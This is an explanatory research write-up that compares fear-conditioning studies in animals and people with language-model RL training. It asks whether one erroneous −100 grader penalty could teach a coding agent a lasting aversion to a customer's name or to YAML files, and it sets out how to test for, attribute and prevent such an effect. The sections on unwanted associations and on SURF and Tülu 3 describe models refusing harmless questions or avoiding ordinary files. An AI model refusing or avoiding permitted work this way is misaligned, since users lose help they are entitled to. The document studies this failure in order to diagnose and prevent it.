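Competition between stimuli protects animals from many false associations. In an experiment that Pearce and Bouton describe, Leon Kamin shocked rats after one stimulus until they had learned the connection, then added a second stimulus. The rats learned very little about the second one because the first already predicted the shock. GRPO has a rough counterpart, since a prompt on which all eight attempts fail produces no update. This doesn't protect the model from a grader bug that affects one attempt in eight.

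The rule applies most directly to the second network in PPO, which predicts rewards and usually learns by reducing squared error. Suppose the −100 led this network to predict a reward of −5 whenever Alice's name appeared. An ordinary success with a reward of 1 would have an advantage of about +6, and a failure with a reward of 0 would have about +5. Until the network corrected its prediction, training would reinforce almost anything the agent did for Alice, including bad work. (Many runs rescale advantages across the batch, which would weaken this effect.) The network could thus learn to predict a penalty without the agent learning to avoid anything.

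### What a stronger shock changes

A conditioned response usually weakens as a new stimulus becomes less like the original one. A graph of this decline is called a generalization gradient. *Gradients of fear* treats a steep gradient as typical of normal learning and a flatter one as a sign that someone distinguishes poorly between threat and safety. If intense events flattened the gradient, the effects of an extreme training penalty might generalize more widely than those of a mild one.

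In *Threat Intensity Widens Fear Generalization Gradients*, Dunsmoor, Kroes and colleagues (2017) tested whether a more intense threat makes people fear a wider range of similar sounds. All 42 volunteers heard a 1,000 Hz tone that sometimes ended in something unpleasant and a 550 Hz tone that never did. For 20 volunteers, the unpleasant event was a weak shock to the wrist. The other 22 received a strong shock with a burst of loud noise and a looming picture of a snake. The researchers then played six new tones between 650 and 1,350 Hz and measured sweating on the palm, which rises with arousal.

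Both groups learned the original association equally well. The weak-shock group reacted much less to the neighbouring tones, at 900 and 1,100 Hz, than to the trained one, while the strong-shock group reacted about equally to all three. This is the clearest human evidence that intensity broadens fear, but the pattern of reactions differed significantly between the groups only for these three tones. Across the whole range of tones, the strong-shock group reacted more, but the pattern did not differ significantly. The volunteers also rated how likely a shock was after each tone, and intensity had no detectable effect on those ratings.

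The volunteers had far more than one trial. The trained tone came with the unpleasant event eight times during learning, then five more times during the test to keep the fear from fading.

The strong-shock group also reacted more to the 1,350 Hz tone than to the one that had preceded the shock. Dunsmoor and colleagues suggest that some volunteers had learned a rule that higher tones are more dangerous. Similarly, in *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization*, when the smallest circle was safe and a medium one signalled a shock, participants most expected a shock after the largest. People can therefore react most strongly to something that never appeared in training.

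Dunsmoor and colleagues followed up work on rodents, in which researchers can vary the shock more widely. Baldi, Ambrogi Lorenzini and Bucherelli (2004), in *Footshock intensity and generalization in contextual and auditory-cued fear conditioning*, gave groups of rats a tone and a shock at one of several intensities. They then measured freezing to the tone, in the original chamber and in a different one.

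| Shock (milliamperes) | Fear of the tone | Fear of the original chamber | Fear of a different chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | No | No | No |
| 0.30 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.90 | Yes, no stronger | Yes, no stronger | No |
| 1.20 | Yes, no stronger | Yes, no stronger | Yes |

Doubling the shock intensity from 0.60 to 1.20 did not significantly increase rats' fear of what had accompanied the shock, but it made them afraid in a different place. Laxmi, Stork and Pape (2003) found in *Generalisation of conditioned fear and its behavioural expression in mice* that generalization in mice depended on the number of tones and shocks as well as on shock intensity.

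Later studies differ on whether the number of shocks or their intensity matters more. Daviu, Molina and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Footshock Number and Intensity on the Behavioral and Endocrine Response*, gave rats either 2 or 15 shocks at either 0.4 or 1.5 milliamperes, with ten rats in each group. Two days later, rats given stronger shocks froze more in a new environment, but the number of shocks had no clear effect. Neither factor affected freezing in the original chamber. In *Conditioning- and time-dependent increases in context fear and generalization*, where all shocks were 1.2 milliamperes, the number did matter. Rats given five shocks came to freeze in a new place over time, while rats given one or two did not.

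Some results contradict the idea that stronger shocks make fear less selective. In *Propranolol can induce PTSD‐like memory impairments in rats*, the chamber predicted the shock and a separate cue did not. Raising the shock from 0.6 to 1.2 or 1.4 milliamperes made the rats more afraid of the chamber but no more afraid of the irrelevant cue. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from the Alice worry. However, these rats had evidence that the cue was irrelevant, which a single episode doesn't provide.

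Part of the broader fear may be sensitization, a general increase in fearfulness after a shock that doesn't depend on an association. *Sound check, stage design and screen plot* distinguishes this from conditioned fear. In C57BL/6N mice, the strain that Radulovic and colleagues used, stronger shocks seem mainly to increase sensitization, but this is not true of every strain. Daviu and colleagues suspect that both conditioning and sensitization affected their rats. After three sessions in the original chamber without shocks, the rats no longer froze in a new environment, but they still moved less than rats that had never received a shock. In a coding agent, the counterpart of sensitization would be a general reluctance to edit files.

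### Strong reactions and accurate memories

*Emotional intensity produces a linear relationship on conditioned learning* (Dunsmoor, 2024) reports an experiment that compared fear with memory. Participants saw pictures of animals and tools, each only once. During the learning phase, half of the pictures from one category ended with a soft tone for 25 people, a barely noticeable shock for 24, and a strong shock with loud noise for 23.

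The stronger the event, the more participants sweated when they saw new pictures from that category. In the strong-shock group, this reaction persisted through 24 pictures without a shock and was still present the next day. By the end of the 24 pictures, these participants no longer expected a shock more from one category than the other, but their skin still responded differently to the two.

The next day, the people who had received the mild shock were the best at recognizing pictures from the affected category. Those who had received the strong shock did no better than those who had heard the soft tone, so greater intensity had strengthened the reaction without improving memory of what had caused it.

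So in people, the intensity of an event can affect a disposition and the memory of that event differently. Similarly, priming in language models did not always increase with memorization.

The experiment also complicates the 2017 result, since in it a strong event produced stronger initial learning. Dunsmoor's explanation is that participants never saw the same picture twice, so they could learn only by generalizing from one animal or tool to the next. An event that increased generalization would therefore also have increased learning.

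### Overgeneralization in people

The most famous human case of fear conditioning is weak evidence. In 1920, John Watson and Rosalie Rayner described an infant they called Albert B., who at first showed no fear of a white rat. They struck a steel bar behind his head when he reached for the rat. After seven pairings in two sessions a week apart, he cried when he saw the rat without the noise, and he later seemed to fear a rabbit, a dog and a fur coat.

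Watson and Rayner studied one child, had no comparison group and relied on their own descriptions of his reactions. When his fear weakened, they renewed it with the noise. They also paired the noise directly with the rabbit and the dog, so his later reactions to those animals can't count as generalization. In 1979, the psychologist Ben Harris showed that textbooks had embellished the story, and later researchers have disagreed about who the child was and whether he was healthy. The fear also took seven pairings to establish, so the case doesn't suggest that one event is enough.

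Clinical research offers better evidence. Dunsmoor and Paz (2015), in *Fear Generalization and Anxiety*, describe excessive generalization of fear to harmless things as characteristic of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other anxiety disorders. *Reduced autobiographical memory specificity is associated with impaired discrimination learning* summarizes two experiments by Lissek and colleagues on panic disorder, in which people have repeated, sudden attacks of intense fear. Patients generalized more than healthy participants and were more easily startled by a signal that had never preceded a shock.

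*Dynamics of Fear‐Generalization Processes and Their Predictive Value*, a plan for a long-term study, describes the increase in fear generalization across anxiety disorders as modest but consistent. The increase can also depend on the measure. In *Contextual Fear Conditioning and Fear Generalization in Individuals With Panic Attacks*, Neueder, Andreatta and Pauli (2019) used virtual rooms to compare 21 people who had panic attacks with 22 who did not. Those with panic attacks generalized more in what they reported feeling but not in their physical responses. In the 2017 tone experiment, intensity affected the physical responses but not the ratings.

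PTSD seems closest to the Alice case because it follows an extreme event. In *Neural substrates of overgeneralized conditioned fear in PTSD* (2017), people with more severe symptoms showed more generalization in brain regions including the right anterior insula and the left ventral hippocampus. *Fear learning circuitry is biased toward generalization of fear associations* found that patients' fear spread particularly to stimuli more intense than the one that originally signalled danger.

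These studies compare people who already have a disorder with people who don't. The traumatic event may have broadened the first group's fear, or people whose fear spreads easily may be more likely to develop the disorder. For a language model, the second possibility would mean that the model's state before the bug matters more than the size of the penalty. Earlier training affected how far a goblin habit and flattery spread, which is consistent with that possibility.

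### Why animals don't associate everything with everything

Animals form some associations much more readily than others. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink flavoured water while each lick set off a flash and a click. They then made some rats ill, with radiation or a toxin, and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but drank plain water with the flash and click. The shocked rats did the reverse, although both groups had experienced the flavour, flash and click together.

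The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't easily explain why animals associate flavours more readily with illness and flashes more readily with shock, because it gives each cue one salience regardless of the outcome. A flavour would have to be more salient than a flash when illness follows, but less salient when a shock follows.

Language models are similarly selective in what they associate, as the tags in Yang and colleagues' tool-use experiment showed, but for a different reason. Evolution presumably prepared rats to connect taste with illness, whereas a language model's associations come from its training text. A model might therefore associate a customer's name more easily with the tone of a reply than with an editing action.

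An animal also learns more slowly that a stimulus predicts a shock if it has already met that stimulus many times without consequence, an effect called latent inhibition. The basic rule fails here too, because it predicts no change during those early encounters, when nothing surprising happens. Gershman's model explains the effect by assuming that the animal tracks how uncertain it is about each cue. Repeated exposure lowers this uncertainty, so the animal learns less from any one event.

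Adam has a similar effect, though not by design, because a gradient spike moves a weight furthest if the weight has received few other gradients. In both animals and models, then, a new feature should be more likely than a familiar one to become associated with the extreme episode. This suggests that the model is more likely to form the association with Alice than with YAML.

### Competition on the very first trial

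In overshadowing, an animal learns less about a cue when a more noticeable one accompanies it. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that finds fruit under a tree with a distinctive shape and smell. The squirrel relies on the smell, so it fails to recognize the tree by its shape once the smell is gone. The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains overshadowing as competition between cues that builds up over several trials.

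In the 1970s, however, Nicholas Mackintosh found overshadowing in rats after a single trial. Under the rule, this shouldn't happen, because each cue gains as much strength on a first trial as it would alone. Mackintosh's own theory also has difficulty explaining the result. As Pearce and Bouton present it, animals pay more attention to cues that have predicted the outcome well, and before the first outcome no cue has predicted anything.

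Gershman's formula does allow competition from the start. If n equally noticeable cues are present on the first trial, and the animal's uncertainty doesn't grow between trials, each cue learns at the rate

$$k = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n\,\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_r^2}$$

where σ_w² is the initial uncertainty about each cue and σ_r² is the randomness of the outcome. If the two are equal, a cue alone learns at a rate of 1/2, each of two cues at 1/3 and each of three at 1/4. The animal knows that only one of the cues might matter, so it gives each of them less credit.

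Plain gradient descent has no such mechanism, but gradient clipping adds one to some training runs. Suppose a prompt has n equally strong features, and the episode's gradient is large enough to be clipped to a fixed length. Each feature's weight then moves 1/√n as far as it would if that feature were the only one, which is 58% as far with three features and 10% with a hundred. Real prompts contain many features, so a long prompt should leave a weaker association with each.

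Adam removes this protection where it would be most useful. The row for a rare name in the input table would move just as far in a crowded prompt as in a short one, because the size of the gradient spike hardly affects how far Adam moves it.

### Where the resemblance ends

Fear conditioning and language model training both involve learning from error and generalizing by similarity. The Rescorla–Wagner rule and a policy update both multiply a surprise by the features that were present, so both affect new situations that share those features. These similarities are enough to make it plausible that the Alice episode would leave a trace. They don't explain why the effects of an extreme event would generalize further than those of a mild one, since the animal results on intensity seem to depend on biology that a language model lacks.

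Dunsmoor and colleagues cite work by Ghosh and Chattarji on the amygdala, a brain region important in fear. After weak shocks, some of its neurons responded only to the sound that had preceded the shock, but after strong shocks they also responded to other sounds. IndiaBioscience's *Why a scalded cat fears cold water* describes the likely cause as a stronger direct route to the amygdala from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals. This route is faster but less accurate than the one through the auditory cortex. In the experiment by Daviu and colleagues, stronger shocks also raised several stress hormone levels.

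A training run has no hormones and no separate pathway for emergencies, and normalization in standard GRPO removes most of a penalty's intensity. Even without normalization, according to the influence formula, a larger advantage increases the effect on the original prompt and on similar prompts by the same factor, so the generalization gradient becomes taller without becoming wider.

It can still look wider. The table shows how a policy that edits files 50% of the time changes if the penalty lowers the log-odds of editing in proportion to a prompt's similarity to the original.

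| Similarity to the original prompt | Fall in editing after a small penalty | Fall after a penalty six times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 23 percentage points | 50 percentage points |
| 0.6 | 15 | 47 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 27 |

After the small penalty, the probability of editing falls about a fifth as much on the least similar prompt as on the original. After the large penalty, it falls more than half as much, but only because the probability on the original prompt can't fall below zero. In log-odds, the drop on the least similar prompt is one fifth of the drop on the original after either penalty.

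The same could be true of some animal results. In Baldi and colleagues' experiment, fear of the tone and the original chamber had stopped increasing before fear of a new chamber appeared. Daviu and colleagues suspect that conditioned fear reaches a ceiling at high shock intensities. If freezing in the original chamber can't increase, the effect of a stronger shock can be seen only in other places.

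Unlike language models, animals also consolidate memories over hours and days, partly during sleep, and their fear can grow without further shocks. In *Conditioning- and time-dependent increases in context fear and generalization*, rats that had received two or five shocks were more afraid after 28 days than after one. In *A mouse model of posttraumatic stress disorder*, mice received a single shock, and sensitized fear in one strain was greatest after 28 days. The behaviour of a saved language model changes only through further updates, and those come from other episodes.

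In *Unconditional stimulus deflation is stimulus specific*, rats learned to fear two cues, and later weak shocks paired with one cue reduced their fear of that cue but not of the other. Training a language model on one customer's files usually affects how it handles another's, so correction might reduce a general reluctance faster than it reduces a rat's fear.

### Predictions that an experiment could check

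Fear conditioning is most useful where its predictions differ from those of the gradient calculations. The table compares their predictions for an aversion to YAML after a single penalty.

| What the tester changes | Prediction from fear conditioning | Prediction from the gradient calculations |
|---|---|---|
| A larger penalty, with division by the group's standard deviation | The aversion spreads to less similar formats | Almost no change |
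| A larger penalty, without division | The aversion spreads to less similar formats | A stronger aversion with the same relative spread in log-odds |
| A longer wait with no training | The aversion may grow | No change |
| More conspicuous features in the prompt | A weaker link with YAML | A weaker link only if something such as clipping limits the update |
| A format the model has rarely met | A stronger link | A stronger link, mainly through weights with few other gradients |

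The most informative test would be to use larger penalties without division. The tester would compare YAML with a close relative such as JSON and with something remote such as an email, and record the change in the log-odds of editing for each. Suppose a small penalty lowers the log-odds by 0.5 for YAML and 0.1 for email. If a larger penalty lowers them by 2.0 and 0.4, both effects are four times as large and the aversion is just as selective. If it lowers them by 2.0 and 1.5, the larger penalty has made the aversion less selective, as strong shocks appeared to do in rats. The influence formula would then be missing something, most likely because it assumes a small step.

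## Testing whether a particular episode changed a disposition

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that varies the size of one reward in a language model's training and then tests incidental cues. The closest studies each lack part of this design. In *R²PO* (2026), researchers inserted redundant formatting tags into a model's successful responses for 10 steps, after 2,000 steps of training. Over the next 100 steps of ordinary GRPO training, the rate of redundant tags rose to 0.875%. But the tags were part of the rewarded responses, not incidental cues, and ten steps contain many episodes. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) multiplied the rewards of bad experiences by 200 to make agents more cautious around a predator, but those agents replayed the experiences repeatedly. In *The Irrational Machine* (2025), a simulated agent keeps making a long detour after a severe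 failure, but only because its design includes a lasting memory of danger.

A developer who suspects the Alice episode therefore has to run the experiment.

### Restarting from before the episode

Unlike an animal, a language model can go through the same training twice, once with an event and once without it. *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) did this for a single pretraining text, using 32 small GPT-2 models in eight sets of four. The models in each set had identical weights until update 200 of 9,536. They then received a batch of 256 rows that differed in only one row. In that row, one model received a short passage about a real person, another a passage about an invented person, and a third a string of random characters. The fourth received the ordinary batch.

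Fifty updates later, models trained on one of the prose passages gave its tokens about 4% more probability than models trained on the other, in all eight sets. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. They would probably have detected an effect as large as the earlier one for the invented person, but the final measurements for the real person were too noisy to rule one out. So one exposure at ordinary strength can have a clear effect that later fades, although the experiment measured recall of a text and involved no rewards.

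The choice of comparison also mattered, because any change to the batch caused some drift. When Speck and Shepard compared the final models with the untouched ones, the largest apparent effect was on a passage that the models had never read. The distance between the weights of changed and untouched models also grew from about 1.4, measured fifty updates after the change, to about 235 at the end, while the changed models' memory of the passage they had read faded. A tester therefore can't use this distance as evidence of a lasting association.

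For the Alice case, the tester loads the last checkpoint from before the bug, including Adam's running averages, and continues training in several branches.

| Branch | Change to the training data | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Whether the aversion appears again |
| Removed | Leave out the penalized attempt | Whether the aversion depends on the episode |
| Normal reward | Replace −100 with the correct reward | Whether the false penalty caused it |
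| Swapped cue | Replace Alice with Maria, or YAML with JSON | Whether the aversion moves to the new cue |
| Spread out | Replace the attempt with 177 attempts at other tasks with Alice and YAML, each with an advantage of −0.5 | Whether one large penalty acts like many small ones |
| Placebo | Keep the Alice group but leave out an unrelated lone failure | Whether any small change has a similar effect |

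Some of these branches can be identical. Leaving out the penalized attempt leaves seven attempts with the same reward, so the group has no effect. If the attempt solved the task, correcting its reward to 1 also makes all the rewards equal and has the same result. If it failed, the correct reward is 0, which gives the same update as −100 when the code divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. In standard GRPO, the normal-reward branch therefore always duplicates another one. Without the division, a reward of 0 gives an advantage of −0.875 instead of −88.4, and the normal-reward branch becomes the most direct test of whether the size of the penalty matters.

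The spread-out branch in the table also assumes a run that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. In standard GRPO, which does, five attempts with an advantage of −0.5 each would total −2.5, about the same as the single attempt's −2.47.

Swapping the name requires only small edits. Swapping the file format is harder because the agent's responses also contain YAML, and the model might assign the edited responses low probability, which would enlarge the update. It is best to swap the name and the format in separate branches. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) provides a precedent for this kind of test. In that paper, certain opening words prompted a model to reason, and changing what the training data associated with such a word could remove its effect.

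In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used removed and placebo branches in reinforcement learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model first learned from ten examples to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Nautiyal then used GRPO to strengthen the habit, adding a bonus of 8 to the reward of some episodes that contained "QZXBT". Retraining without those episodes lowered the habit's frequency by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three seeds. Removing the same number of other episodes, chosen at random, had no effect. This shows that the design can work with GRPO, but Nautiyal removed many episodes at once, and the bonus rewarded the habit directly.

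### Keeping the branches comparable

The later prompts should come in the same order in every branch. The responses will still differ, because each branch's model writes its own. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define the influence of a training sample z as

$$I(z) = f(\tilde\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$$

Here θ is the final weights, θ̃ with the subscript −z is the final weights after removing z and replaying the rest of the run, and f is the measured quantity, such as the rate of avoiding YAML. Removing a sample changes the later weights directly, and also indirectly because a different model collects different training data. Comparing branches that generate their own responses measures both effects together.

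The tester can isolate the direct effect by training both branches on the same recorded responses. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) used a similar control with pairs of identical small models. Both models in a pair trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on the answers. That model later learned a new task faster.

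Schulz also reset the optimizer before the new task, so that only the weights could carry over the effect of earlier training. In the Alice case, an extra branch could restore Adam's averages from before the episode and leave the weights unchanged, to test whether the inflated second moment slows correction.

In an earlier experiment by Schulz, where the models wrote their own answers, some of the models that later learned fast did worse than their twins when they started the new task. An episode could therefore make a model quicker to learn an aversion later, even if a tester can't measure any aversion now.

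The tester should first measure the disposition about 25 updates after the episode, once Adam has applied most of the episode's direct effect, then again after several hundred updates and at the end of the run. The later measurements are needed because the effect can change. In a simulated spacecraft-landing task, Liu and colleagues found samples that seemed harmful at first but improved the agent in the long run.

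It is also worth confirming that each branch started from the intended checkpoint. One of Nautiyal's runs had silently resumed from an interrupted attempt and mixed data from two runs, but it still passed a basic check that training had worked.

### Measuring the effect

The tester first has to define avoidance, for example as declining a task or converting the file to another format without being asked. Each test task then comes in a YAML version and a JSON version. If a is the share of tasks on which the model avoids the file, the effect is

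$$D = (a_{\text{original, YAML}} - a_{\text{original, JSON}}) - (a_{\text{removed, YAML}} - a_{\text{removed, JSON}})$$

Suppose the model in the original branch avoids 9% of YAML files and 6% of JSON files, while the one in the removed branch avoids 4% of each. Avoidance is then 5 points higher in the original branch for YAML and 2 points higher for JSON, so D is 3 points. Zhao and colleagues' narrowness measure makes a similar comparison between prompts but has no control branch.

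With n tasks in each of the four cells and a baseline rate p, the standard error of D is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{4\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a baseline of 4% and 2,000 tasks per cell, this is about 0.9 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 2.5 points. Detecting an effect of 1 point would take about 12,000 tasks per cell. (Using the same tasks in both versions and both branches can reduce these numbers, because some of the variation cancels.)

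This calculation covers only the randomness in the test tasks and the model's answers to them, and training adds more. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing only the random seed of a GRPO run moved a measure of consistency by 1.3 to 2.8 points, about the size of the effect in question. Some behaviours, such as the hidden command in SilentCall, vary far more between seeds.

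If D varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the smallest effect the tester can reliably detect with eight seeds and 2,000 tasks per cell is again about 2.5 points. Even an unlimited number of tasks would reduce this only to about 2.3, so the tester should use extra computing time for more seeds. Using different episodes may be better still. Speck and Shepard point out that testing another passage would have taken as much computing time as another seed and shown whether the result was true of more than one passage. A tester could likewise give a false −100 to episodes with other names and formats.

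A simple test is to count how many seeds show an effect in the same direction. If there is no real effect, each direction is equally likely, and the chance that all eight seeds agree is 2/2⁸, or 0.8%. With five seeds it is 6.3%, so even perfect agreement would not be significant at the 5% level. An effect found with few seeds may also fail to replicate. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports an improvement with six seeds that did not appear with eighteen new ones.

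Testing many cues also raises the chance of a false positive. If a tester checks 20 independent cues at the 5% level and none has an effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant. The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by 20, which raises the smallest detectable effect in the single-seed calculation from 2.5 to about 3.4 points. Choosing one main cue before looking at the results also helps.

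The tester can also check the result without these formulas by using placebo cues, which here are names that were not in the episode. The tester calculates D for Alice and for 49 of these names. If Alice's name is no different from the others, it has a 2% chance of giving the largest effect. The names should be about equally common, since the model may treat rare ones differently for reasons unrelated to the episode.

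### Finding cues that nobody suspects

The Alice episode contains two obvious cues, but a real prompt might contain hundreds. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces two automated search tools that can help narrow them down. SURF looks for prompts that trigger an unwanted behaviour, and TURF looks for the training data that might explain it.

SURF starts with a description of the behaviour and a large list of prompt attributes, such as "The query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes. The model under test answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the behaviour. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute the weight

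$$w(a) = \sum_{j:\, a \in A_j} s_j$$

where A_j is the set of attributes behind prompt j and s_j is its score. Attributes with higher weights appear more often in the next round. The process runs for up to about 20 rounds, usually in 15 parallel searches.

Murray and colleagues found misplaced behaviours in every model they tested. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, answered "Is 5+8=13?" by saying the sum was incorrect and then giving 13 as the correct answer. When they searched for prompts that cause unwarranted refusals, all 75 final prompts did so in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, compared with 13% in Gemini 3 and 1% in Claude Opus 4.5. The search selected prompts for failure, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the models refuse in ordinary use. But the failures remained nearly as common when Murray and colleagues rephrased the prompts, so few of them depended on the exact wording.

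TURF takes one bad response and works backwards:

1. Before the search, a language model lists ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every training response. TURF groups similar prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters.
2. A language model picks out the attributes of the bad response that best explain what is wrong with it.
3. TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
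4. It counts which clusters of prompt attributes occur most often with those responses.
5. The attribute of the failing prompt that belongs to the most frequent cluster is the suspected trigger.

Murray and colleagues applied TURF to Tülu 3, a model with public training data. Tülu 3 tended to answer formally worded questions with code. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses came from a single coding dataset.

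Tülu 3 showed something closer to an aversion when it refused many harmless questions about the iPhone 13. A simple keyword search of its training data found several refusals to give technical details of that phone. The model had apparently learned to refuse questions about the phone instead of requests for confidential information. This is good evidence that a few examples can make a model associate a name with refusal. But the name was the subject of those examples rather than irrelevant context, and supervised training showed the model exactly how to refuse.

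Murray and colleagues also retrained a model to test a suspected cause. About 250 of the model's training examples corrected false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. After training, the model denied true claims as well, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It did this less often when they retrained it without these corrections or added examples with true claims.

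To test the Alice question, a tester could run SURF on the original and the removed branch and look for attributes that gain weight only in the original. The attribute list would need to include the details of the Alice prompt, since Murray and colleagues drew theirs from Tülu 3's training data. They also found that adding a system prompt greatly reduced the failures, so the tester should search with the system prompt the agent will use.

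TURF would be less useful here because it has so far searched only supervised training data, and one episode could supply at most ten of the 1,000 response attributes it retrieves. A high count would still help by pointing to a repeated cause.

A more targeted method is to edit a prompt and see whether the behaviour changes. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes using a system called CHIVE to automate this. One language model searches a second model's answers for surprising behaviour, then changes parts of the prompt to test possible causes. The second model answers each version ten times. If the behaviour has a baseline rate of 4%, the standard error for ten answers is about 6 percentage points, so this approach can find strong cues but would usually miss a slight bias.

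Developers can also examine training data through the model's internal activity. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into features that ideally each represent one concept. It compared the features of preferred and rejected responses in a DPO dataset, both overall and for particular kinds of prompts. The overall differences predicted 90% of the variation in how features changed after training, while the differences for particular kinds of prompts predicted 58%. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that some kinds of prompts were too rare, at around 0.1% of the data, to change the model noticeably. A single episode in a long training run makes up a much smaller share of the data.

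The same kind of internal measurement could provide an extra test of the branches. *The Value Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's activity that reflects how favourably it represents something. After training made a model prefer one word from a list, that word scored higher on this measure even in ordinary sentences, with 49 other words as controls. A tester could compare the scores for "YAML" between branches, though it is unclear whether one episode could change them measurably.

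### Estimating an episode's influence without retraining

Retraining dozens of branches takes a lot of compute, so researchers also try to estimate what removing an episode would do. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) scores each sample in a round of PPO by multiplying its gradient with the gradient of the behaviour being studied, much like the influence formula for the effect of one step on another prompt. The score covers only that round. It also depends on the examples chosen to represent the behaviour, and *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) warns that poor examples make such scores less accurate for language models.

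Liu and colleagues extended the estimate to later rounds and compared it with actual retraining on two simulated robots. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was only about 0.2, though a simpler gradient method did worse, at 0.06 and 0.14. The comparison covered just two consecutive rounds of training, whereas the Alice question may involve thousands of updates.

An example's influence can change sign during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to learn the properties of animals and plants. The example "dog" helped the network learn about sparrows while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but hindered this once it was learning to tell mammals from birds. Classical influence functions assume that training has settled at a stable solution, so they are unreliable at a mid-training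 checkpoint.

Nautiyal's results are the most relevant to an extreme episode. Ranking training steps by gradient length, without any information about the "QZXBT" habit, identified the steps with bonus episodes at more than four times the rate of chance. In two of three seeds, this did at least as well as the best method that used information about the habit. Without normalization, the Alice update would have an unusually long gradient, so these methods might attribute almost any behaviour to it.

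Methods for picking out individual responses were unstable. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, one method scored 0.62 on one set of a model's responses and 0.53 on a new set from the same model. Looking only at the gradients of the "QZXBT" tokens gave a more consistent signal. For now, though, influence scores are better for choosing which episodes to test in branches than for deciding what an episode caused.

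### Results that can pass for an aversion

The test tasks should share no wording with the original prompt, and the tester should vary the customer, the task and the format separately. Otherwise, the tester could mistake recall of the episode for an aversion. A few near-copies of the original prompt can be used to measure recall separately.

A general rise in refusals can also look like an aversion to YAML, even with a JSON comparison, if the two formats start at different rates. Suppose the model avoids 20% of YAML files and 4% of JSON files before the episode, and the episode raises the log-odds of avoidance by 0.5 for both. The rates become about 29% and 6%. D is then nearly 7 points, although the model's caution has increased equally for both formats. Calculating D in log-odds as well as percentage points would show that the increase was equal.

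Some prompts suggest the behaviour they are meant to measure. Asking "Would you rather avoid this YAML file?" could increase avoidance in every branch, possibly more in a model that has become generally cautious. It is better to assign an ordinary task and record what the agent does. Nautiyal's test prompts similarly contained "frobnitz" but never asked for "QZXBT". The grader, whether a person or another model, should not know which branch each result came from.

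A search such as SURF tends to select prompts on which the model happened to fail, so the effect on those prompts will usually look larger than it is. Once the search has suggested a cue, the tester should write new tasks to test that cue and run them on branches with new seeds.

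## Preventing and undoing unwanted associations

Testing the Alice episode properly requires repeating part of the run many times. Checking that every reward is in the allowed range takes almost no work, and would have caught the −100 reward before it affected the weights. Later remedies take more work and usually affect other training too.

### Checking rewards before the update

The coding agent's grader should return a number between 0 and 1, so the training code can reject any other value. Replacing the −100 with 0 helps only if the run doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives the attempt the same advantage whether its reward is −100 or 0.

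Quarantining the attempt, or leaving it out of training but keeping it for inspection, is safer. The code has to remove it before calculating the group's mean, so that the other seven attempts, which have equal rewards, cause no update. If the code removes it afterwards, a run without division gives each of the seven an advantage of +12.6 with no penalty to balance it, and training strongly reinforces whatever they have in common.

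A range check can't catch a correct attempt that receives 0. Running the grader again on every failure catches some of these errors. If the grader wrongly fails 2% of correct attempts at random, a second run reduces this to 0.04%, and the share of groups of eight correct attempts that contain a false failure falls from 15% to 0.3%. A second run doesn't help if the grader fails on the same file every time.

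Supervised training offers some evidence for removing outliers instead of shrinking them. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary instructions weakened its resistance to harmful requests. Gradient clipping made the training steps smaller but kept the same examples, and with the best clipping setting, 31.2% of attacks on the model succeeded. When the researchers instead left out the examples with large gradients, 10.2% succeeded.

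### Ranks and fixed-size advantages

Another approach is to ignore the size of the rewards. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, rank the attempts in a group and space their advantages evenly from +2 for the best to −2 for the worst:

$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,(\rho_i - 1)}{G-1}$$

Here ρ is the attempt's rank, with 1 the highest. A reward of −100 has the same effect as any other last place.

Ranking also preserves the differences between the other attempts. In a group with four successes, three ordinary failures and the −100, standard GRPO gives the successes an advantage of +0.37 and the ordinary failures +0.34. If tied attempts share their average rank, GOPO gives the successes +1.14 and the ordinary failures −0.86.

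The tie rule matters with a pass-or-fail grader. If the code breaks ties arbitrarily, the seven successes in the Alice group get advantages from +2 down to −1.43, even though they all earned the same reward. Choi and colleagues tested GOPO only with learned reward models, whose continuous scores rarely tie. On summarization and chat tasks, GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

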